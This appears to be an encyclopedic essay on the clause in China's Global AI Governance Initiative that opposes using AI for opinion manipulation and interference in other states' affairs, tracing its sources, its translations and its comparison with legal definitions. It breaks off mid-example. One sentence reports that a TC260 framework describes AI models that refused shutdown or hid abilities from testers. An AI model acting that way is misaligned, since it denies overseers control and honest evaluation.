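# AI and interference in other states' internal affairs in China's Global AI Governance Initiative

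## The text of the clause and its origins

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a Chinese government statement of October 2023 on how states should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Its eleven proposals cover topics ranging from privacy and risk testing to military AI and the representation of developing countries. One sentence in the second proposal, which deals with AI across borders, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and intervene in the internal affairs of other states. This sentence, the interference clause, applies the principle of non-interference, which Chinese diplomats have invoked since the 1950s, to AI.

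Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in a speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on 17 and 18 October 2023 for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. It took up little of the speech. A summary by China's Ministry of Commerce lists it under the fifth of Xi's pledges, on science and technology, after a promise of more joint laboratories. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full English text online on 20 October as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, then sent it to the Secretary-General, and the UN circulated it on 30 October as General Assembly document A/78/565, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Zhang asked for it to be circulated under five agenda items, including information security, cybercrime and the convention on biological weapons.

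The Initiative is not law. It was circulated to every UN member state, but circulation involves no vote. Its proposals are introduced with "we would like to suggest the following" and phrased as "we should" and "we oppose", and no state has to sign anything. The closest it comes to an institutional mechanism is the eleventh proposal, in which China supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. China does not propose that this institution hear complaints about interference, and the Initiative sets up no other body that could.

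### What the second proposal covers

The first sentence of the proposal calls on those who supply AI products and services to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". A company that offers a chatbot in Kenya, for example, should follow Kenyan rules on data and content. This is an ordinary condition of doing business, but where local law forbids criticism of the government, the supplier's chatbot should presumably avoid such criticism too.

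In the interference clause, China opposes using AI "for the purposes of manipulating public opinion" or to spread disinformation. It also opposes using AI to meddle in the "internal affairs, social systems and social order" of other countries or to endanger their sovereignty.

"Manipulating public opinion" could cover anything from running fake accounts to biasing a search engine's results, and the text does not distinguish manipulation from persuasion. In English, "disinformation" usually implies intent to deceive. The Chinese term, 虚假信息, means "false information", so it also covers untrue stories that people pass on in good faith.

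Internal affairs are the matters a state may decide for itself, such as its constitution or who governs it, though their extent is disputed. A simple case of interference is a foreign government paying an opposition party's campaign costs. A 2025 report of the United Nations International Law Commission mentions support for opposition parties among interventions that may be unlawful. "Social system" is the official Chinese term for a country's political and economic order, which in China means socialism under the Communist Party. "Social order" is a looser term, and almost anything that disturbs public calm, such as a wave of strikes, could count as disrupting it.

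Much of what the clause describes is elsewhere called an influence operation, an organised effort by a state or its agents to change opinion or decisions in another country, often with its origin hidden. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) gives the example of Romania's presidential election of November 2024, which it says was disrupted by digital manipulation and AI from abroad. Some sources restrict the term according to who carries out the operation. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, applies it to authoritarian states that try to undermine liberal democracies. The clause has no such restriction, so it would also cover a democracy's covert campaign inside an authoritarian state.

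The clause defines none of the acts it lists. It does not specify who the offender must be, so the actor could be a government, a company, an exile group or an individual. It also does not distinguish between open and concealed sources. A public broadcaster that uses AI to translate accurate criticism under its own name and a network of fake citizens could both count as manipulating opinion. The clause does not mention coercion, which international law treats as the defining feature of unlawful intervention, and it provides no remedy for a state that believes it is a victim.

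The English phrase "for the purposes of" does point to intent, but the text offers no way of showing what someone's purpose was, and the Chinese version has no equivalent phrase. Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has commented on the Initiative, argued in a 2024 interview that governments should sort AI risks by whether someone causes them on purpose, because technical safeguards can deal only with accidents. *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (Backer, 2024) reproduces the interview alongside the Initiative. Lang's distinction would help here, because the clause uses the same word for a false scandal about a foreign politician that a language model generates by accident and one that a ministry orders, though the two call for different responses.

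### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

The clause is more pointed in Chinese than in English. The Chinese version of the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, opposes exploiting 人工智能技术优势, an *advantage* in AI technology, while the English has only "using AI technologies". In Chinese, the clause is therefore aimed at states that are ahead in AI, which in October 2023 meant chiefly the United States.

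Advantage is relative, however, and Chinese companies have one over most of the countries that buy from them. A literal reader in one of those countries could therefore use the clause against Beijing. A literal reading might also permit a poor state to run fake accounts on a free, off-the-shelf model, since it would be exploiting no lead over anybody, though the drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. The English wording omits "advantage", which closes this gap but also removes the accusation against states that lead in AI.

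The sentence on suppliers is also longer in Chinese. Besides obeying the other country's laws, suppliers should 接受他国法律管辖, accept its legal jurisdiction. These duties are separate, because a company can follow a country's rules and still argue, when the regulator there fines it, that the regulator has no authority over a firm without an office in the country. The Chinese wording rules out that argument. Backer's unofficial translation keeps the phrase, as "accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws", but omits "advantage", as the official translators did.

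The English and Chinese versions also differ in grammar, though the significance of this is open to interpretation. In the English, manipulating opinion and intervening in internal affairs both follow "for the purposes of", so each is objectionable by itself. The Chinese is a string of verb phrases: manipulate opinion, spread false information, interfere in another country's internal affairs, endanger its sovereignty. The light comma (、), which Chinese uses inside lists, separates the first two, and a full comma sets off each of the others. This can be read as means and end, with someone interfering by manipulating opinion and spreading falsehoods. On that reading, the clause covers spreading falsehoods only when this interferes in another state's affairs, while the English wording covers it regardless.

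Chinese has words for "thereby" and "in order to", but the drafters used neither, so the clause can still be read as a plain list. The rest of the Initiative does not settle which reading is right. The same construction appears twice in the fourth proposal, and the translators rendered it once as a purpose (forming exclusive groups "to obstruct" other countries' AI) and once as a simple "and" (creating barriers "and disrupting" supply chains).

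There is little evidence that the English omits "advantage" and foreign jurisdiction for diplomatic reasons, although the omissions make the text less objectionable to the US government and American technology companies. The English of the same fourth proposal also drops 恶意 ("maliciously") in two places where China complains of states that hold back others' AI, which makes the complaint broader. Loose translation would explain both kinds of omission. Whatever the reason, the United Nations document gives English as its original language, so the shorter wording is the one that China formally put before other governments.

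### Earlier texts behind the wording

The clause's oldest source is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. The Governments of India and China (1954) wrote them into the preamble of an eight-year agreement on trade and pilgrimage between India and Tibet. The third principle is "mutual non-interference in each other's internal affairs". The other four, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (1954), are respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The agreement shows why the scope of internal affairs matters so much to Beijing. It refers to the "Tibet Region of China", so India's promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs covers Tibet.

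The 1954 principle concerned states in general. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) shows that the idea that information could be used for interference entered this line of texts from Russia. In submissions to the UN around 1999, Russia said the main threats included the use of information to "undermine the political, economic and social system of other States" and "domination or control in the information area". The proposals made no progress at the UN at the time but had more success in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the security bloc that China and Russia formed with four Central Asian states in 2001. Its members signed an agreement on information security in 2009.

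Two years later China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan brought the ideas back to the United Nations as a voluntary International Code of Conduct for Information Security, set out in *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2011). States that joined would cooperate in curbing information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability" and their "spiritual and cultural environment". They would also try to stop other states from using "core technologies and other advantages" to threaten a country's political, economic and social security. That phrase is a forerunner of the reference to advantage in the Chinese text of 2023. The 2011 Code does not contain a pledge to stay out of internal affairs.

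That pledge first appeared in the January 2015 revision, which China and five other states submitted in the *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (United Nations, 2015). In the Chinese text that the United Nations circulated, the third commitment is not to use information technology to 干涉他国内政 (interfere in other countries' internal affairs) or to damage their political, economic and social stability. The 2023 clause uses the same verb, 干涉, with the same object. Meyer (2015), in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict*, writes that the revision "does retain" a rejection of interference, but the 2011 version did not reject interference in those words.

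In 2011, the language about other countries' stability was part of a duty to suppress information, regardless of who had written it, but in 2015 it became a promise about a state's own conduct. The 2023 clause follows the 2015 model. In it, China opposes certain uses of AI but does not ask anyone to take content down.

Critics of the Code had worried chiefly about censorship. Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, thought officials could fit almost anything under the headings of the 2011 text, and that a server hosting an opposition group's website might count as "hostile" activity. McKune accepted that the Code addressed real fears, more so after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures strengthened the charge that the United States and its partners exploited their dominance of the information space. But she objected that its sponsors wanted international backing for controls they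 already imposed at home. She also noted that China tended to cite the Code as proof of its good faith when others accused it of digital espionage. Grigsby (2015) recalls in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* that Western governments largely dismissed the 2011 version. At the start of 2015 the revised Code existed only as a letter to the Secretary-General, and the Initiative went to the UN in the same form.

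The censorship objection applies less to the interference clause, which calls for restraint rather than suppression. It still applies to some extent, because a government that labels foreign criticism as interference has a ready reason to block it.

China's Global Initiative on Data Security supplied the other half of the second proposal. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it on 8 September 2020, according to *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020). The text, *Global Initiative on Data Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020), does not contain the phrase "internal affairs". The closest it comes is a call on states to oppose the use of data stolen from critical infrastructure to "undermine other States' national security and public interests". But it also calls on companies to obey the law "of the State where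 they operate" and on states to respect one another's sovereignty and jurisdiction over data. Together, these provisions nearly match the Chinese version of the 2023 sentence on suppliers. The AI text seems to have been drafted with close reference to the data text. Both introduce their proposals with the same sentence, and both use the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" when welcoming companies and civil groups.

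Unlike these sources, the 2023 Initiative names public opinion as a target of attack and falsehood as a means of attack. The Codes referred to information that incites or destabilises, whether true or false. The Initiative also replaces "stability" with "social systems and social order" as the things a foreign state must leave alone. In both versions of the Code, "advantage" appeared in a passage on supply chains and concerned who controls the equipment, while in the Chinese text of the Initiative it concerns who can sway a foreign public.

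The Initiative has no paragraph on freedom of expression, though both Codes did. The 2011 Code made the freedom to seek, receive and spread information subject to national law, and the 2015 Code made it subject to the limits that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows. McKune thought the 2015 paragraph put far too much emphasis on those limits. The Initiative mentions privacy, the "rights and interests of humanity" and freedom as a common value, but it has no right to expression, even a qualified one, that could be weighed against the interference clause.

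## Use of the clause in Chinese AI policy and diplomacy since 2023

The text that follows the interference clause most closely is non-binding technical guidance on AI risks, published in September 2024, eleven months after the Initiative, by TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 wrote in the opening paragraph that the guidance was meant to implement the Initiative. The diplomatic texts of the same period include less of the clause, and some omit it.

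### Cognitive warfare in the first Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists risks and countermeasures for each group of them. One of its "cognitive risks" is the use of AI "in launching cognitive warfare". Under that heading, TC260 repeats the clause almost word for word, warning that AI can be used to "interfere in internal affairs of other countries, social systems, and social order" and to endanger other countries' sovereignty.

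Around the clause, the committee replaced the phrase about manipulating public opinion with a list of fake news, images, audio and video. It also added terrorism, extremism and organised crime. The Initiative mentions these in its third proposal, which concerns groups that might misuse AI, but the committee lists them as kinds of content. A new sentence says that AI can shape "public values and cognitive thinking" through social media bots that gain "agenda-setting power", meaning power over which subjects people argue about. Ten thousand bots could gain this power without posting anything false, for example by asking about a real hospital scandal until newspapers cover it.

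Cognitive warfare is a term in Chinese policy and scholarship for contests between states over what people believe and how they think. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, an article on generative AI and international security, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) argue that the technology makes campaigns more effective by producing large amounts of material quickly and cheaply. They add that this material is not bound by the limits of human writers, so it can evolve rapidly and pollute the information environment for a long time. They expect deeper divisions between states and a greater risk of conflict.

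They write of "different international actors" (不同国际行为体) and don't treat one country as the only attacker. Qi Haotian of Peking University is similarly even-handed in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a 2026 collection of essays on US-China relations in AI from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Qi worries that masses of fake recordings or news could mislead the other side's public and decision-makers when Beijing and Washington already distrust each other.

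This even-handedness is hard to reconcile with the clause. Interference has an offender and a victim, and the remedy is for the offender to stop. The Framework instead proposes a form of armament, as both sides would pursue in a war. It calls for more research on technology for testing AI-generated content to "prevent, detect, and navigate" cognitive warfare.

Such technology would help only partly, because a good detector can show that a machine wrote a post, but not who ordered it, whether it is true or whether it came from abroad. It would also miss posts written by paid humans, and it would flag a shopkeeper's complaint about taxes if a chatbot had tidied it up.

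The entry is also odd because, taken literally, it concerns harm to other countries, and one would expect a Chinese standards committee to worry first about harm to China. TC260 expressed that worry in a separate entry on content, where it wrote that AI-generated material can threaten national security and "ideological security". Perhaps the drafters copied the clause without rewriting it from China's perspective.

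Whether the entry reflects real concern depends partly on whom the Framework is for. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that the second version is mainly for a domestic audience, which in their view makes it more likely to show what Chinese officials and experts actually think. The link to the Initiative and the official English translation suggest a foreign audience. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that guides the project, released the document during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The first version had also led quickly to domestic standards. TC260 drafted a plan for them within four months, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn.

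If they are right, the cognitive-warfare entry is more than a diplomatic gesture. It still binds nobody. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use the Framework's guidance as a ruler to measure companies against. They can apply it to a Chinese company whose chatbot produces false news, but are much less likely to apply it to a government department that runs a campaign abroad.

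### The versions of 2025 and 2026

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists the main changes as a new category for wider social and environmental effects, a scale of five risk levels, and advice for each stage in the life of an AI system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a move from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual". Neither account mentions cognitive warfare among the changes. Sheehan and Singer don't either, so whatever the drafters did with that entry, outside readers did not treat it as an important part of the revision.

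The new scale is poorly suited to assessing interference. It grades a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, how capable the system is and how widely it is used. If a ministry used a crude model to interfere in a small neighbour's election, the risk might score low on capability and extent of use. The grade would then reflect the harm only if an assessor counted a foreign election as a sensitive setting.

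Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and its tie to the Initiative looks looser. The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the first two versions as implementing the Initiative, but presents the third as a response to new trends in AI. The foreword to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) doesn't mention the Initiative. In 2024 the opening principles included a commitment to "effectively safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests". The 2026 principles still mention national security but not sovereignty, and they add a call for common rules on catastrophic risks.

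Much of the drafters' attention had moved to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The chapter on risks in use now opens with agents, followed by robots and other embodied AI, then cyberattacks. A panel describes models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers. Wen says this is because what agents do online now affects the physical world. None of this conflicts with the interference clause, but a government could face the dangers at the front of the document without any foreign enemy.

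Version 3.0 does repeat one passage from the Initiative in almost the same Chinese words. In that passage, part of the fourth proposal, China opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers and cut AI supply chains. Version 3.0 adds export controls and attributes the conduct to 个别国家, "certain countries". The first version had a similar entry that also blamed "certain countries", whereas its entry on cognitive warfare blamed no one. TC260 was evidently willing to blame foreign governments over chips and software.

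Chinese diplomats use the Framework too. The day after its release, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when a reporter asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. Xinhua's report of his answer, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), names misuse and loss of control as dangers but does not mention foreign interference.

### Texts addressed to other governments

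The World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) on 4 July 2024, two months before the first Framework. The declaration keeps the first half of the clause but omits the second, with its references to internal affairs and sovereignty. Participants resolve to "jointly combat the use of AI to manipulate public opinion" and to fight the making and spreading of disinformation. The declaration still requires suppliers to follow local law, and now also to respect the customer country's "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values".

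The change of verb from "oppose" to "combat" matters because jointly combating manipulation means acting against other people's speech, which brings the text closer to the 2011 Code of Conduct. The participants attached the condition of "respecting and applying international and domestic legal frameworks". This could restrain censorship, since international law protects expression, but it could just as easily permit censorship under domestic law.

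The commitment is broader in the Chinese version of the Declaration than in the English. China (2025), a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, reproduces both versions. The Chinese sentence is a promise to combat manipulation of opinion and the fabrication and spread of false information, but it omits the words "the use of AI". Read literally, it covers false information produced without AI, such as a rumour that someone typed by hand. A court might still interpret it as limited to AI, because the surrounding paragraph is about AI security.

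Also in July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution led by China on cooperation in AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data or trained people. That September, China published a plan for carrying out the resolution, which starts from "sovereign equality" (主权平等) and offers joint laboratories, model development and ten further training programmes by the end of 2025. The plan calls for removing racism and other bias from algorithms and protecting diverse civilisations, but it does not mention opinion manipulation, disinformation or interference.

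The same is true of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which the Shanghai conference published a year after the Declaration. "Respecting national sovereignty" is among its guiding principles, and the eleventh of its thirteen points repeats the idea for digital governance in general. Its closest match to the clause is a proposal to make AI services traceable to prevent "misuse and abuse". The plan also encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and train people abroad, presenting a lead in AI as a reason for generosity, whereas the Chinese wording of the clause presents it as a danger.

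China has not abandoned the clause, however. The 2025 submission to the UN commission puts the Initiative first, with the clause unchanged, followed by the three later texts that shorten or omit it. Diplomats may be keeping the full wording on record while choosing language for each new text that more governments can accept. They may also have wanted to concentrate on development aid, and the documents don't show which motive prevailed.

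The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is the newest part of this diplomacy. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, presents it as a cooperation platform for the Global South. Geopolitechs expected it to represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the internet regulator concentrated on rules at home. By September 2026, TC260 was describing it in version 3.0 as an authoritative and open platform on which countries could align their strategies, rules and technical standards. The Initiative provides no forum for complaints about interference. An organisation like this could in principle hear them, but none of these descriptions includes that role.

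### What the clause does for China

China turns a question about AI safety into one about relations between states by placing manipulation next to sovereignty. A fake video of a politician can be a consumer problem, a crime or a platform's failure. Under the clause, it can also be an offence against the country, which makes the government the natural party to complain and decide how to respond.

A state that leads in AI can harm others by using the technology against them or by withholding it. The Initiative objects to both, addressing the second in its neighbouring proposal on technology barriers. Both are reasonable fears for a government that buys its AI from abroad. China's own position on withholding technology is less consistent. In the first Framework, TC260 complained of other countries' export restrictions but also told Chinese developers to observe "export control requirements"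 when they supply models abroad.

Yao's report supports a sympathetic reading of the clause, although it covers AI governance in general. Yao argues that a few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data, models and standards, and that without effective cooperation the rest may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters". Export controls and technology alliances narrow smaller states' choices further. Yao notes that many of these states already want more control of their own. India is building datasets in more than twenty-two languages, and Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais on AI over four years. On this reading, the clause gives weaker countries a principle to cite against a supplier that could also influence their politics.

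Yao's Malaysian example shows the difficulty. Malaysia's "sovereign" AI system runs on Chinese chips and uses models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Running open models on its own machines gives a country more control than using a foreign chatbot would. But a country that switches from one dominant supplier to another is still dependent, and Yao accepts that cooperation should not create new dependence.

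Sheehan and Singer give grounds for a more sceptical reading. They find that China's *binding* AI rules have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They also find that the second Framework partly reflects fears about the Communist Party's ability to control the information environment. They aren't writing about the interference clause, but McKune objected that the Code of Conduct gave international cover to domestic controls, and their finding suggests that the same objection may apply to the clause.

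The sceptics have better evidence about what Beijing enforces, because anyone can read the binding rules. The sympathetic account better explains why other governments might listen. But if fear of interference were central to China's appeal in the developing world, the capacity-building plan and the Action Plan should mention it, and neither does. They offer equipment, training and a general respect for sovereignty.

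### The talks with the United States

In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents met in Beijing and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Tsinghua center's account of the agreement does not list the topics, but earlier contacts give some indication of them. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the center, recalls that the first official round, in Geneva in May 2024, covered technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

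Interference has had little place in these exchanges. Dong Ting, another researcher at the center, observes that US-China discussions of AI safety have expanded over two years to include military uses, advanced models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but have hardly touched on disinformation. Disinformation usually comes up in international discussion as an accusation, and Dong would like the two governments to treat it as a shared problem.

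Some of the center's other suggestions are similar. Sun lists deepfakes' damage to public trust among the risks that both countries face, and Qi treats fake material as a possible cause of miscalculation between two armed powers. If the subject reaches the official talks, it will probably be as a shared risk, because the two governments can discuss a forged video that might start a crisis without first agreeing on what counts as interfering in each other's affairs.

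## What counts as interference: international law, China and Western governments

International law forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide for itself. China uses a broader concept, which can count hostile propaganda as interference even if it coerces nobody. Western governments have written their own definitions, most of which depend on deception or on which government is behind a message. A campaign that doesn't break international law can therefore still lead to up to 20 years in prison in Australia for the person who runs it.

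### Coercion in international law

UN member states adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration in 1970 without a vote. It prohibits states from intervening, directly or indirectly, for any reason, in another state's internal or external affairs. That wording alone might cover a critical newspaper article. A narrower passage prohibits using economic, political or other measures to coerce a state into giving up control of its sovereign rights.

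The leading judgment on intervention is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Under paragraph 205, an act is prohibited intervention if it bears on something the other state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. The court held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming, training and paying the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It declined to hold the same of the US trade embargo and cuts in aid. The court gave almost no reasons, but this part of the ruling means that even heavy pressure on a government is not automatically coercion.

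Most propaganda falls well short of this. If a foreign radio station urges listeners to vote out their government, they can switch it off, or listen and vote for the government anyway. Lies don't obviously take away that choice, since a person who believes a lie still chooses, though with bad information. The rule also binds only states, so a victim has to show that a government was responsible for the broadcast.

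Some lawyers have tried to stretch coercion to cover election interference. The easiest case is a state that hacks the count and changes the result, because this replaces the voters' choice. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, called this a clear violation in a 2016 speech. Michael Schmitt goes further in *"Virtual" Disenfranchisement* (2018), arguing that a covert campaign can be coercive because voters who do not know that a foreign state is talking to them cannot weigh its words properly, and so lose some of their freedom to choose. Jens David Ohlin, writing in 2017 about Russia's operations in the 2016 American election, thought coercion a poor fit and relied instead on a people's right to self-determination.

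Schmitt is right that deception can spoil a choice, as fraud spoils a contract, but contract law treats fraud and duress as different wrongs. His argument also needs a threshold. Without one, a government that secretly paid for a single accurate article would be coercing the country where it appeared. States have not agreed on a threshold, though some have moved toward his view. New Zealand's 2020 statement on international law in cyberspace gives a long, coordinated disinformation campaign against another country's pandemic response as an example of a possible breach. For now, a covert campaign of ordinary size probably does not violate the rule.

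### China's wider notion

The UN text closest to China's position is resolution 36/103, a declaration on intervention and interference. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1981 by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions. The opponents were mainly Western states, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves, but they can be evidence of what states accept as law. The divided vote makes this declaration much weaker evidence than the Declaration of 1970.

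The 1981 text requires states to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's internal affairs. The propaganda does not have to be false or its source hidden. Coercion is only one of many wrongs the text lists, which also include the "exploitation and the distortion of human rights issues" as a means of interference. States also have a duty to combat false or distorted news that "can be interpreted as interference", but the text does not specify who decides what qualifies.

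However, the declaration also gives states and peoples a right of free access to information and obliges states to work against massive and flagrant violations of human rights. If a foreign minister publicly condemned a massacre, she could cite one paragraph to defend her statement, and the accused government could cite another to object to it. The declaration does not rank the two paragraphs.

China has applied similar ideas to the internet. Its *National Cyberspace Security Strategy* (2016) lists threats to political security, including the use of networks to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and attack their political systems (攻击他国政治制度). The Chinese verb covers both verbal and physical attacks. The *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017) adds that each country may choose its own model of internet regulation. In a 2021 paper for UN talks on information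 security, China extended sovereignty in cyberspace to data and information inside a state's territory, as well as to its equipment.

Taken together, these statements can cover open criticism of a political system. Suppose a foreign newspaper publishes a signed online article arguing that China should hold competitive elections. The article involves no deception or coercion, but it attacks China's political system and reaches readers in territory where China claims authority over information. It could therefore count as interference under these statements, even if Chinese officials do not object to every such article.

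The best argument for the wider notion is that the coercion test favours powerful states. A country with global broadcasters and social media platforms can try to sway a small neighbour's voters for years without coercing anyone, while the neighbour has no comparable way to respond. Many of the states that backed the 1981 declaration had been colonies within living memory, and they had reason to worry about non-military interference as well as invasion. But the argument lacks a way to distinguish interference from persuasion. People in the small country may also want to hear what outsiders think of their government, and the wider notion mostly leaves that for the government to decide.

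### What Western governments call it

The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, currently defines this on its page *The threat landscape* as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, "values, procedures and political processes". The behaviour must be "manipulative in character", intentional and coordinated. State actors, non-state actors and their proxies can all engage in it. EEAS (2021), which proposed the definition, explains that proxies can be groups that a foreign actor covertly finances and controls.

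The content of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) need not be false. EU DisinfoLab (2023) points out that the definition moves attention from narratives to behaviour, such as running a coordinated set of fake accounts. It also notes that FIMI is hard to counter under existing law because it is "mostly non-illegal", and that this puts pressure on lawmakers to write new rules.

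American law puts less weight on method. Title 50 of the US Code, as reproduced in govinfo's *War and National Defense* in September 2024, defines "foreign malign influence" as "any hostile effort" by or for a covered government to influence American policy, elections or public opinion "through overt or covert means". The covered countries are Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, plus any that the director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center adds. A later compilation, PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense*, has the same definition but leaves out one recent statute, Public Law 119-60. The definition sets the scope of an intelligence centre's analysis and does not create a crime.

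Britain and Australia have made foreign interference a crime. The offence in the UK's *National Security Act 2023* carries up to 14 years in prison. It requires a link to a foreign power, "prohibited conduct", and either intent to cause an "interference effect" or recklessness about causing one. Interference effects include interfering with how people take part in an election, affecting how officials do their jobs, and prejudicing the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The Act's provisions on *Foreign interference* (2023) define prohibited conduct as a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation. A misrepresentation can concern "a person's identity or purpose", and it can consist entirely of true information presented misleadingly.

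Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews these laws for Parliament, concludes in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) that a general loss of trust in institutions is not an interference effect. A foreign network that only made Britons more cynical would fall outside the offence, unless prosecutors could prove a further aim such as keeping people from voting. The Initiative's interference clause has no such limit, because "social order" can cover cynicism too.

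Australia's 2018 Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018) makes interference an offence for people who act for or with a "foreign principal", which can be a government, a foreign political organisation or an international body. They must intend, or be reckless about, influencing a political process or the exercise of a democratic right, supporting foreign intelligence work, or prejudicing national security. Part of their conduct must also be covert, deceptive or threatening. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 15 if they were only reckless about the effect.

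Australia's government describes foreign interference to the public more narrowly than its criminal law defines it. The Department of Home Affairs' *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* describes interference as conduct that either threatens a person or is "clandestine or deceptive and detrimental to Australia's interests". The offence doesn't require detriment, so it could cover a foreign government's secret campaign to raise voter turnout. Jake Blight, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, complains in LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press* that the main offence "doesn't require interference", only conduct leading up to it. He adds that the meaning of "covert" is still unclear, since businesses often keep their dealings secret for innocent reasons.

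| Definition | Who acts | Is secrecy needed? | Is falsehood needed? | Harm to state or voters? | Is otherwise lawful speech caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | States | No | No | State | Rarely, since it must coerce |
| Resolution 36/103 | States | No | No | Mainly state | Yes |
| Interference clause | Anyone using AI | No | No | Both, mainly state | Yes |
| FIMI | State and non-state actors, proxies | No, but conduct must be manipulative | No | Both | Yes |
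| Foreign malign influence | Listed governments and their agents | No | No | Both | Yes, without penalty |
| UK offence | Anyone with a link to any foreign power | No, but a false identity can suffice | No, but misleading speech can suffice | Both | Yes, if misleading |
| Australian offence | Anyone acting for or with a foreign principal | Yes, unless there is deception or a threat | No | Both | Yes, if covert |

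None of the seven definitions requires a false statement, but they differ on whether concealment matters. Concealment can make it a crime to spread an accurate story in Britain or Australia, but it makes no difference under American law or the 1981 declaration.

### Three invented cases

**Covert posting of accurate information.** A government runs 5,000 fake local accounts in another country. Before an election there, it uses them to post AI-written stories about a candidate's real tax debts.

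This is probably not unlawful intervention, because voters remain free to ignore the debts, although the victim would have a case under Schmitt's argument. It is a standard example of FIMI. The clause covers it as manipulation of opinion, and the 1981 declaration covers it if the stories amount to hostile propaganda. In Britain, the false identities are misrepresentations. Hall says the offence was designed partly for "sock-puppets", and he includes true information that seems to come from ordinary citizens but really comes from a foreign power. Under Australian law, the relevant facts are that the network is covert and aims to influence votes. American law covers it only if the target is American and the government behind it is on the list. The statutory term would not apply to the same accounts run by an unlisted ally until the director added that ally.

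A state broadcaster uses AI to translate a report condemning another government's treatment of prisoners, and airs the report under its own name.

The coercion test clearly excludes this. A government objecting to the report could cite the clause and call the report an exploitation of human rights issues under the 1981 declaration, though a fair reading of "distortion" would require an error. American law covers overt means, so it could apply to the broadcast if a listed government aimed it at Americans and officials considered it hostile.

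Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) should exclude programmes that a state openly puts its name on, since doing so is not manipulative. The European External Action Service does not always apply this distinction. It writes that China's FIMI activities "consist of promoting its message", which every embassy does, as well as building its presence in the global information space and suppressing critical voices.

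The British and Australian offences also exclude an honest, open programme, but a programme could fall within them more easily than it seems. In Britain, misleading editing could count as misrepresentation. In Australia, the offence can apply if "any part" of the conduct is covert, which could include reporters' routine protection of their sources. In INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, Blight recommends amending the offence so that ordinary journalistic confidentiality does not bring journalists' work within it.

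A company sells foreign customers a chatbot that refuses to discuss the protests the company's home government forbids people to mention. The customers don't know about the filter.

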